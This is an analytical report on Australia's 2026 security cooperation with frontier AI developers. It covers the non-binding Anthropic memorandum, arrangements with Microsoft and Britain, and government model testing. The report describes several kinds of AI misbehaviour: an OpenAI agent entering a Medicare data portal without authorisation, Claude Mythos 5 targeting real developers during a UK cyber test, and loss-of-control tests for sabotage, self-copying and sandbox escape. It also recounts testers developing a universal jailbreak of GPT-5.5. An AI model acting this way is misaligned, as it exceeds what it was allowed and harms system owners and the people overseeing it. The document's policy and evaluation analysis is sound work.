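# Security cooperation between Australia and frontier AI developers

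## What Australia and AI companies can exchange, and who takes part

Under security cooperation between Australia and frontier AI developers, Australian government agencies obtain models, test results, warnings and secure computing sites from the companies that build the most capable general AI systems. These companies are American, chiefly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Australia has no frontier developer of its own. Its agencies want the strongest models to help defend networks. They also want to know what attackers could do with those models, and what the models could do without being told to when a test goes wrong. For both, they depend on firms that answer to another government. Australia signed its first memorandum with one of these firms, Anthropic, in April 2026.

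### Why they cooperate at all

A developer trains its models, tests them internally before outsiders see them, and keeps the records of what they did. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which followed an OpenAI agent's entry into a government data portal, is based on the premise that developers have the best view of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks. It adds that even developers do not yet know how far the risks extend. Australia can therefore hope to get the best available information from developers, but it may be incomplete.

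The agencies know who is attacking Australian networks and how, and much of this information is classified. A developer can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but intelligence analysts are needed to judge whether that code would add anything to what a particular hostile state already has. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) argues on similar grounds that Australia's government testers should stick to national security evaluations that draw on intelligence about adversaries, because the United States can get broader testing elsewhere.

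Australia also depends on American developers for frontier AI. By Merchant's count, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13. The most advanced were all American, and Merchant rules out China as a supplier for sensitive work. Building frontier models in Australia looks unaffordable. One estimate in the report puts the cost of frontier development at around US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal for domestic capability is for A$4.5 to 5 billion over five years. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the cost would still be more than ten times the proposed funding.

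Some official advice suggests less urgency. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), an advisory for all Commonwealth agencies, treats applying security fundamentals consistently as the government's most effective defence. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the full advisory tells agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected. That seems right for a department looking after its own systems, where patching and access control provide most of the protection. It fits the national cyber agency less well, since that agency has to protect infrastructure across the whole economy. A department that never buys a frontier model can also still find one on its network, as Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme, did in 2026. The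 advisory therefore weakens the case for buying models but not the case for warnings.

### The parties

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which gathers signals intelligence and advises the country on cyber security, has the most direct use for a strong cyber model of any Australian agency. It also depends heavily on partners. When ASD (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 30 April, three weeks after the model was announced, it relied on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluation body, and cited none of its own.

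The Department of Defence's chief AI and information officer, Chris Crozier, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that the department was very cautious about AI tools located abroad because they could leak information and somebody overseas could switch them off. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports his evidence and that of the other agencies at the same hearing.

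The Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is responsible for testing. The minister, Tim Ayres, said when announcing the Institute that it would assess AI's risks as they change (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Under the government's plan, it advises regulators but has no regulatory powers of its own. The department also seeks AI investment, so the same minister oversees the testers and signs cooperation agreements with the companies they test.

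The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet coordinates across all of these. It wrote the Rapid Review and has housed a new Office of AI since July 2026. Home Affairs leads on national security policy for AI. The National Cyber Security Coordinator brings agencies together when a serious cyber incident happens and depends on them to share what they know. The Rapid Review called for stronger information sharing between the Coordinator and the technical agencies. The Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) already has provisions on how the Coordinator may use and disclose information about incidents. One of its headings refers to information given voluntarily by an "impacted entity", which means the organisation an incident has hit. A developer whose agent broke into somebody else's system is in a different position.

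Parliament questions AI companies in public. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee whose remit includes national security, data sovereignty and the development of Australian AI capability. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Pearlman (2026) recounts his appearance in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

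Australia also works with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which are Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The five countries' agencies share advice as well as intelligence. Cyber Daily covered their joint warning on AI and cyber risk in June, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred Australian organisations to joint Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, which are models that act on computers over many steps with little human direction. The partnership lets Australia learn about models it has not tested itself. However, the United States government can also restrict what American developers export.

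### Five things that can change hands

It helps to keep apart five things that public statements tend to run together under words like "access" and "partnership".

- Use of a model means that an agency gives a model tasks and gets work back. ASD, for instance, uses the most advanced models available to it over a digital link to the United States.
- Access for testing means that evaluators get a model in order to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic has undertaken to take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's Safety Institute.
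- Information about risks covers what a developer or an agency has learned before anything goes wrong. Anthropic has also said it will share its findings on emerging model capabilities.
- Reports of incidents give notice that a model has caused harm or gone beyond its limits, with enough detail for the recipient to act. OpenAI's disclosure to Services Australia was one, though the Rapid Review judged its timing and method inadequate.
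- The place where a model runs settles whose soil the computers stand on and, separately, who operates them. NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, has a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI in which the building is Australian and the models run on Microsoft's cloud.

Australia can get one of these without getting the others. ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told the September hearing that her agency had the strongest models available, but that it was learning about abnormal behaviour and escapes by AI agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations. The same companies gave ASD excellent access to models but poor incident reporting. Similarly, having data centres in Australia does not by itself give Australia control over them. Merchant points out that most data centre investment in Australia comes from American cloud companies, which keep control of the chips and services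 inside. Even if a developer physically transfers a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has to make a new transfer for each new version.

In return, Australia can offer land, energy, planning approvals, a market and its agencies' knowledge of threats. The Rapid Review recommended staff exchanges and technical placements with developers. It also advised the government to keep encouraging developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, to gain leverage over them. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's department, described what the government hopes to gain from companies that train models in Australia as "access and influence". Merchant thinks the leverage is real but undeveloped, and that a close ally cannot credibly threaten to withhold what it offers anyway.

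### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

A memorandum of understanding records what its signatories intend but does not bind them, so either side can withdraw without breaching anything. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) contains the usual statement that it is "not intended to have legal effect", and it commits neither party to future arrangements. The department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) followed three weeks later. Merchant still sees value in such documents because a partner that has publicly affirmed a relationship suffers political damage if it abandons it. That damage is hard to measure, and a company under legal orders from its own government may have to abandon the relationship anyway.

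A company policy has more force, but only over the customer. The developer decides who may use which model and for what, can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and can change the rules on its own. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to the US government and a small group of mostly American firms through Project Glasswing, and admitted Australian organisations only in later rounds. OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to users it had vetted. Australia had no legal ground to object to either decision. Contracts often include a clause requiring the customer to follow the developer's policy, and it then matters a good deal whether the clause fixes the policy as it stood at signing or includes every later revision.

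A contract binds both sides to its terms, and a court can order a remedy for breach. Unlike a memorandum or a policy, it can oblige a supplier to provide a stated service for a stated period. Either party can end it on the agreed conditions. The parties cannot enforce what they left out. For example, a contract for the use of a model gives the buyer no right to hear about an accident in the developer's own testing unless it includes that right. Contracts are also subordinate to the law of the supplier's home country. Amazon Web Services will operate a A$2 billion cloud for Australia's Top Secret material, due in 2027. Merchant assesses that contractual protections and Australian jurisdiction would give Canberra real means of resisting an American direction to such a provider, but would not guarantee success.

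Only a statute can compel a company that has agreed to nothing. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed one for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that it would require independent evaluation, security controls and rapid notice of incidents, with a regulator to impose penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments among the duties. Until Parliament passes such a law, whether a developer warns Australia about its own model's misconduct depends largely on goodwill.

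These exchanges also depend on American law. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its strongest models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Its memorandum with Australia, then less than three months old, did not keep the models available there. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that the freeze lasted three weeks. Australia can pass a law requiring a developer to report to it, but it cannot make the US government let the developer sell its models.

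### The National AI Plan on security and incidents

The policy behind the memoranda is the National AI Plan, which the government released in December 2025. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, keeps existing law as the foundation and leaves each regulator in charge of AI harms in its own field. Under the plan, the Safety Institute studies "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and how its developer built it, and helps agencies respond to "downstream" harms, the effects on people once a system is in use.

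The chapter covers national security only briefly. The government expects AI to worsen existing threats and create new ones. It makes Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police responsible for mitigating the most serious risks, and promises to keep working with the Five Eyes and other countries' safety institutes. Home Affairs also coordinates a multi-agency group on AI and synthetic biology. The chapter does not require developers to report anything. Merchant criticises the plan's wider approach for taking continued access to frontier models for granted.

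For a major AI incident, the plan relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which assigns each kind of hazard a lead minister and a coordinating agency. The government undertook to consider how AI harms fit within it. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors doubted that they fit at all. They noted that the nearest category, the cyber incident, covers events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of those. They wanted AI incidents to have their own category and plan, developers to be included in the arrangements before a crisis, and decisions to be made in advance about who may restrict or pause a model.

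The OpenAI incident bore them out, though for a slightly different reason. Unauthorised access to a data portal clearly falls within the cyber category, so the definition was hardly the obstacle. The Rapid Review found that the government's processes worked well for malicious attacks, but that officials were unsure how novel this event was, so the wider policy questions did not get early attention across government. A new category would help more with the weapons case than with an incident that looks ordinary at first.

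By then the government had moved away from the plan's reliance on existing law. In 2025 it had dropped the idea of a dedicated AI Act, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced Australian Standards for AI in July 2026, and the November proposal added the safety and security duties.

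### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Australia and Anthropic sign a memorandum | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Australian Signals Directorate |
| 9 April | ASD publishes guidance on the cyber risks of frontier models | Australian Signals Directorate |
| 23 April | Australia and Microsoft sign a memorandum | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
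| June | An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal | Xinhua |
| June | Anthropic withdraws its strongest models after an American order | iTnews |
| Three weeks later | The United States lifts the restrictions | iTnews |
| 15 July | The government announces Australian Standards for AI | Albanese and colleagues |
| September | The government commissions the Rapid Review | Xinhua |
| 18 September | ASD, Defence and other departments testify in Canberra | Information Age |
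| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney | Pearlman |
| 10 November | The government proposes legal duties and accepts the Review's 18 recommendations | Xinhua |
| 30 November | Due date for the parliamentary committee's report | Baker McKenzie |

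## The April 2026 memorandum between Australia and Anthropic

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the memorandum in Canberra on 1 April 2026. It has five short numbered parts and a closing statement on its legal nature. National security appears in one clause. Most of the rest concerns investment, energy, skills and research, and the government's papers suggest that it wanted investment most.

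### The negotiations

In February, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, met Amodei at a summit in India. His brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), lists what Australia wanted, starting with major investments. It then has questions about who would pay for grid connections and about the company's difficulties with Australian copyright law. The last item is a commitment from Anthropic to work with Australia on frontier AI safety and security.

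The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the ministers' brief for the signing six weeks later, also puts investment first. It lists the Australian AI Safety Institute, Home Affairs, Finance and the Prime Minister's department as consulted on the brief, but not ASD or Defence. Those two may have been consulted separately about the memorandum, but their absence from the list is consistent with how little the memorandum covers their work.

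### The clauses

Part 1 is a preamble except for its last line, clause 1.4, which states that the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in the ways that follow. Most of the later items depend on the verb "intend".

In the text published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the security clause (2.1) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions", including the Safety Institute. The purpose is a shared understanding of emerging capabilities, opportunities and risks that bear on safety and national security. This is a much weaker aim than testing, and the word "evaluation" does not appear in the memorandum. The clause also does not specify who must provide what to whom. Anthropic staff could satisfy it by giving one briefing a year, or the company could satisfy it by giving government testers a model months before release.

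The clause is less strict about who may take part. It names the Safety Institute only as an example, so ASD could join the exchanges without a new document. Nearly eight weeks after the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes an agreement with Britain, still referred to the Institute as "currently being established". Clause 2.2 adds only that Anthropic will explore a larger presence in Australia and work with universities, including on safety research.

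Under Part 3, which covers the economy, the parties will use Anthropic's Economic Index, its data on how people use Claude, to study productivity in mining, farming, health care and finance. In some of the memorandum's firmest wording, Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's Expectations for data centres, which are published conditions on matters such as energy. Simon Writer, the acting deputy secretary who led for the department, had asked Anthropic on 10 March to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the Expectations, two weeks before the government released them.

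Part 4 is headed "Promoting supply chain security", but its single clause is narrower than that. It covers forecasting what infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the region, and making Australia a "trusted regional hub", which together amount to having enough data centres and power. A security official would more likely take supply chain security to mean that nobody can tamper with the product or cut it off. When Anthropic withdrew its strongest models in June under the American order, clause 4.1 had no provision for it to warn Canberra, keep an older model running or seek an exemption for Australian agencies. The government's memorandum with Microsoft has nearly the same forecasting language in a part that also covers economic impacts, where it seems to fit better.

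Part 5 covers start-ups, training and the public service. Anthropic and the government will "explore opportunities" for officials to use Anthropic's models, and one stated aim is that the models reflect democratic values. Merchant rates Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as stronger on use by officials, because each commits the company to deploying AI inside government.

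### Why it has no legal effect

The memorandum is not a contract under Australian law, because the disclaimer in its closing statement shows that the parties did not intend to create legal relations. Even without the disclaimer, a court would struggle to find that a party had breached an intention to explore something.

The statement also rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. This mainly protects the government, because agencies have to be able to show other suppliers that they buy on merit, and Anthropic cannot later claim that the government promised it contracts. The reference to regulatory decisions also mattered because the government was then considering changes to copyright law in which Anthropic had a large stake.

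Finally, the memorandum allows the parties to make separate arrangements on particular subjects. The ministers' brief relies heavily on this provision, describing the memorandum as a "head agreement" under which departments and Anthropic would "possibly" negotiate detailed collaborations on matters such as AI safety. In commerce, a head agreement normally fixes the main terms and leaves the details to later contracts, but the memorandum fixes very few main terms.

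### What Anthropic added in its announcement

On the day of the signing, Anthropic described the arrangement in firmer language than the memorandum contains.

| Subject | Signed memorandum | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | Exchanges to promote a shared understanding | Anthropic will share its findings |
| Testing | Not included | Anthropic will take part in joint safety and security evaluations |
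| Early access to models | Not included | A feature of its arrangements with the US, the UK and Japan, which it says the Australian one mirrors |
| Economic data | The parties will draw on the Economic Index | Anthropic will share Index data with the government |
| Money | No sum | A$3 million in credits for four research institutions |

The two most useful security promises, to share findings and to join evaluations, therefore appear only on a company web page. Anthropic could drop either one without departing from anything it signed. This makes no legal difference, because a promise in the signed text would not bind Anthropic either. But it weakens Australia's political position, because the political damage that Merchant expects a defecting partner to suffer is presumably greatest when the abandoned promise is in the signed text. Officials who want a particular model tested by a particular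 date also have no clause to cite.

Anthropic says early access has helped other governments form an independent view of frontier AI, and it compares the Australian arrangement to theirs, but it does not promise Australia early access. Six days later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which ASD assessed based on British tests.

Press reports blurred the difference between intentions and agreed terms. Wong and Shteyman's AAP report, *'Better world'*, listed the shared findings and the evaluations as terms of the agreement. Rintoul's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* gave the memorandum a dollar value, although the document itself contains none. The ministers, Ayres and Charlton (2026), were more careful in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, which referred to the company's "intent" to work with the Safety Institute on understanding cutting-edge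 capabilities.

Anthropic may have been willing to sign a text closer to its announcement. In October it signed a memorandum with Singapore, and *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that it pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models. That report is suggestive at best, because reporters had also overstated the Australian text. The Microsoft memorandum is better evidence that Canberra could get more. Three weeks after the Anthropic signing, the government obtained a clause under which Microsoft "will engage" in exchanges that include methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities.

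### What the text leaves out

The only date in the memorandum is the date of signing. The document sets no deadlines, schedule of meetings, review or end date. It also does not give Australia access to models before release, or assure Australian users that they will keep access to the models they already have.

The memorandum also has no provision for incidents, although officials had thought about them. The department released an agenda for a technical safety discussion between the government and Anthropic, which included the item "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety". If an Anthropic agent had broken into a government system that spring, the memorandum would not have required the company to tell the government, and it named no office for the company to contact.

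The memorandum also does not cover classified work. Analysts can discuss a hostile state's capabilities only with people who hold clearances and on systems approved for classified information, and the memorandum arranges for neither. The intelligence-based evaluations that Merchant recommends would need a separate agreement, which could exist without the public knowing. ASD already has the strongest models available, although nothing in the April text provides for that.

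The memorandum does not mention military use. At the time, Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense after refusing to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Evan Frondorf, who heads external policy for the company's safeguards team, told an Australian Senate committee on 12 March that Anthropic supported lawful defence and intelligence use, Information Age reported. The Australian government could have asked for a sentence on how that position applied to an ally. Leaving it out probably made the memorandum easier to sign, but it left Australian agencies dependent on the company's usage policy.

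There are no remedies either, and no procedure for settling a disagreement. If one side does nothing, the other can complain or walk away.

### The arguments over its value

Supporters value the memorandum mainly as a starting point. Ayres called it a clear signal that Australia was "open for business" where investment matched its priorities, and Charlton said the country needed technology partners who shared its values. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents such arrangements as a way to build relationships and set expectations. Amodei said the memorandum gave the collaboration "a formal foundation". Elizabeth Whitelock, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association, welcomed the memorandum as an important step but said global partnerships must serve national priorities. Merchant wants much firmer terms on access but would still build on it.

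Another argument for the memorandum is that it was faster than legislation. The government announced its intention to make such arrangements in December 2025 and made the first one four months later. The legal duties it proposed in November 2026 have yet to pass Parliament. An agency that needs to talk to a developer this year cannot wait for a statute, and a company whose staff already meet the Safety Institute has at least some contacts there. The memorandum does not require any meetings, however, so this benefit depends on whether they happen.

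Toby Walsh, a professor of computer science at the University of New South Wales, made the main criticisms on the day. He told AAP that Australia should put real funding into AI rather than rely on a non-binding memorandum. He also argued that safe Anthropic models would not be enough, because Australians use models from Google, OpenAI and others. His second point looks stronger in hindsight, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal in June belonged to OpenAI, which had no federal memorandum. However, a memorandum on the same terms as Anthropic's would not have obliged OpenAI to report the intrusion any sooner.

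The Australian Financial Review's *Experts Warn Australia Against Settling for Handshakes in AI Data Centre Negotiations* (2026), published the day after the signing, objected to the memorandum on commercial grounds. It argued that every major AI company wants Australian land and grid connections, so the government should exchange them for enforceable commitments. On this view, Canberra publicly endorsed Anthropic and received only statements of intent in return.

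Anthropic had commercial interests to pursue in Canberra. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a week before the signing, the company offered to bring its copyright and data centre staff to meetings with officials. Writer welcomed a meeting on copyright and invited the Attorney-General's Department. Amodei also met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April to discuss entering the Australian market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). By July, the company was linking a $21.6bn investment to the copyright rules it wanted, and one politician called the proposal a "dirty deal", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026).

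The government negotiated security cooperation together with data centres, through a department that wanted the data centres, and security got one loosely worded clause. That is a fairer complaint than the claim that Anthropic used the memorandum to obtain favours, which the evidence above does not show. The memorandum's closing statement expressly excludes regulatory favours, and the government had also put investment and copyright on its own list in February.

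### Memoranda with other companies

Microsoft is the only other AI company with a published federal memorandum, and it has two. The first, between Microsoft and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates from 23 April. It carries the same disclaimer of legal effect as Anthropic's but goes further on security. It includes their existing work with ASD on Cyber Shield, a joint cyber defence programme, and with Home Affairs on digital resilience. Microsoft also agreed to work with the Safety Institute to study how people come to rely too much on chatbots.

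Tarre (2026), in *Microsoft & Australia sign digital resilience deal*, reports that Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, signed the second agreement in June with Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs. It covers threat information, incident response and help for critical infrastructure providers, and sets up a continuing dialogue to check progress. This is much closer to what security agencies need, perhaps because a security minister negotiated it. But it treats Microsoft as a cloud and software supplier that helps fend off attackers, and misbehaviour by a developer's own model is a different problem.

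OpenAI and Google have no comparable federal document. OpenAI's memorandum in its Australian programme is with NEXTDC, for a computing campus in Sydney. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour. This is again a pledge on a company's own website. Google's AI laboratory has signed an agreement with Britain on "AI opportunities and security", the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025).

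Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that Malinauskas visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in August 2026 and signed a memorandum with its president, Greg Brockman. A state can bring a developer into its schools, hospitals and offices, but it has no signals intelligence agency or national body for testing models, so a state agreement cannot replace a federal one on security.

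## Testing models for national security risks with the AI safety institutes

Anthropic's promise to take part in joint evaluations with the Australian AI Safety Institute appears only on Anthropic's website. Australia has little experience with such evaluations, and much less than Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24. The UK institute's publications since then show what a government has to do at each stage of testing and how much of that the developer controls.

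### How a government tests a model

Britain's testers depend on developers volunteering their models, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Testers and developers therefore first have to agree on which version the testers get, for how long, and what the testers may publish. The government also has to decide which models are worth testing. In 2024 the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

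Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. Testing after release needs no special arrangement if the model is on public sale, but by then attackers can use it too. If the developer turns off the model's safeguards, testers can learn the most it can do, which matters if someone steals it or breaks its protections. Leaving the safeguards on lets testers find out how much work it takes to get past them. Some of this testing requires the company to be unusually open. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave British and American testers deep access to their systems in 2025.

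Testers then choose tasks. For cyber risk, they can have the model attack a simulated network. Biological risk is harder to test because no responsible tester would have a model make a pathogen, so testers use substitute tasks. In October 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less effective. Tests for loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, have examined whether models would sabotage safety research, copy themselves or escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

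To test a model, evaluators connect it to software that lets it issue commands, and they limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) it can read and write. They repeat each task, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time, and they read the records of what it did. The token limit has a large effect on the results. The British institute has found that raising it increases the capability measured, so a test with a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is.

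Tests can also do harm. In a British cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute found no resulting damage. It began building controls on when agents can reach the internet and real-time monitoring to block malicious ones, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In November, the Australian Signals Directorate issued *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with safeguards reduced or disabled. It advises testers to use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown, and warns against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to contain the model.

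After the test, the evaluators report to the developer, which decides what to change. British testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, which bypassed the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but a configuration problem prevented the testers from checking how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The public therefore had no independent confirmation that the fix was good enough.

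The last decision is what to publish. Britain often publishes scores but does not promise to. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked which companies had provided their latest models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gave no running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Allies without their own tests must wait for whatever Britain chooses to release or share privately.

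### A worked example: the 32-step network attack

Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

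The harder test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

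Most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. But an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high rate. At 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

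That calculation assumes that an attacker can fail without consequences, which was true in the simulation. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert. On a monitored network, defenders might well stop the attacker after the first failed attempt. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

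In May the institute published further results for the same range, including a newer version of Mythos Preview, in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

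With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The result on "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, is harder to attribute to chance because no model had completed it before. By then the institute's shorter tasks were also becoming too easy. The newer models almost always completed the longest of them, even with a small token budget, so those tasks could no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities.

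In July, Britain's AI Security Institute compared leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that on cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, Australian defenders may have only months between a British warning about a restricted model and the release of an unrestricted equivalent.

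The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) advice on Mythos Preview, which relied on the April test, also shows the risk of using somebody else's results. ASD told organisations that the model often failed to progress where networks were segmented, particularly between ordinary IT and industrial systems, and that this reinforced the value of existing controls. According to the more cautious British account, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of "Cooling Tower", so its failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. The test also had no defenders, so it could not show how well defences work. It is therefore weak support for ASD's reassurance about existing controls, and two weeks later the newer version of the model had completed the range. ASD's recommendations to patch promptly and limit exposure are still sensible.

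### The Australian AI Safety Institute in late 2026

The government announced the Institute in November 2025. In *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), HSF Kramer expected it to follow the British model and centre on independent testing of advanced systems. It has started much smaller. According to Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Andrew Charlton described it in July 2026 as "a national testing capability". Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI.

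Weatherall puts the Institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years and Shepparton News at A$29.9 million, or a little over A$7 million a year in either case. Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$10 million. Britain allocated around A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, nearly 16 times the Australian total. When the independent senator David Pocock raised the gap at a Senate hearing in June, the minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the Institute would have features comparable to those of its peers, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

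Ayres is partly right. Australia does not have to build everything itself, because Britain gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, its framework for evaluating models. But Australia still has to pay for skilled staff, computing time and the secure facilities that the July incident showed to be necessary. Australia's AI Safety Institute has in-house technical specialists but gives no staff number on its website. It works with ASD, the wider intelligence community and CSIRO, the national science agency.

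The Institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a model, inspect a company or stop a release. If it found a serious problem, it would have to persuade the developer or another agency to act.

As of early December 2026, the Institute had not published its own evaluation of a frontier model. Its public testing record consists of joint exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies of which Australia is a founding member. The two main exercises predate the Institute. One, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The other tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats, and the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations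 across domains* (2025) credits researchers from CSIRO, the non-profit Gradient Institute and several other Australian organisations.

These exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods. They gave Australian researchers useful practice, but a government could not use them to determine whether a particular new model threatens its power grid. The Institute's work since its founding has had a similar emphasis. It contributed to the network's July guidance on automated tests, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It is working with the Gradient Institute to study the risks that arise when AI agents interact, and with CSIRO on keeping models' behaviour in line with their users' goals. It may also have tested models privately for other agencies.

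### The memorandum with Britain

Charlton and Narayan signed a memorandum between Australia and the United Kingdom in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to an overview by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the two institutes aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, share good practice in testing, carry out joint research and support the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that they will track how AI could help both cyber attackers and defenders, and that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible.

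Australia gains more from this. Its new institute can learn from people who have tested most of the leading models, and a few months in London could teach an Australian evaluator things that published methods leave out. If Britain shares results early, ASD could also use them in its first advice on a new model. For Mythos Preview, ASD issued initial guidance two days after the announcement but didn't add the British findings until 30 April. How much Britain can share will presumably depend on its agreements with each developer.

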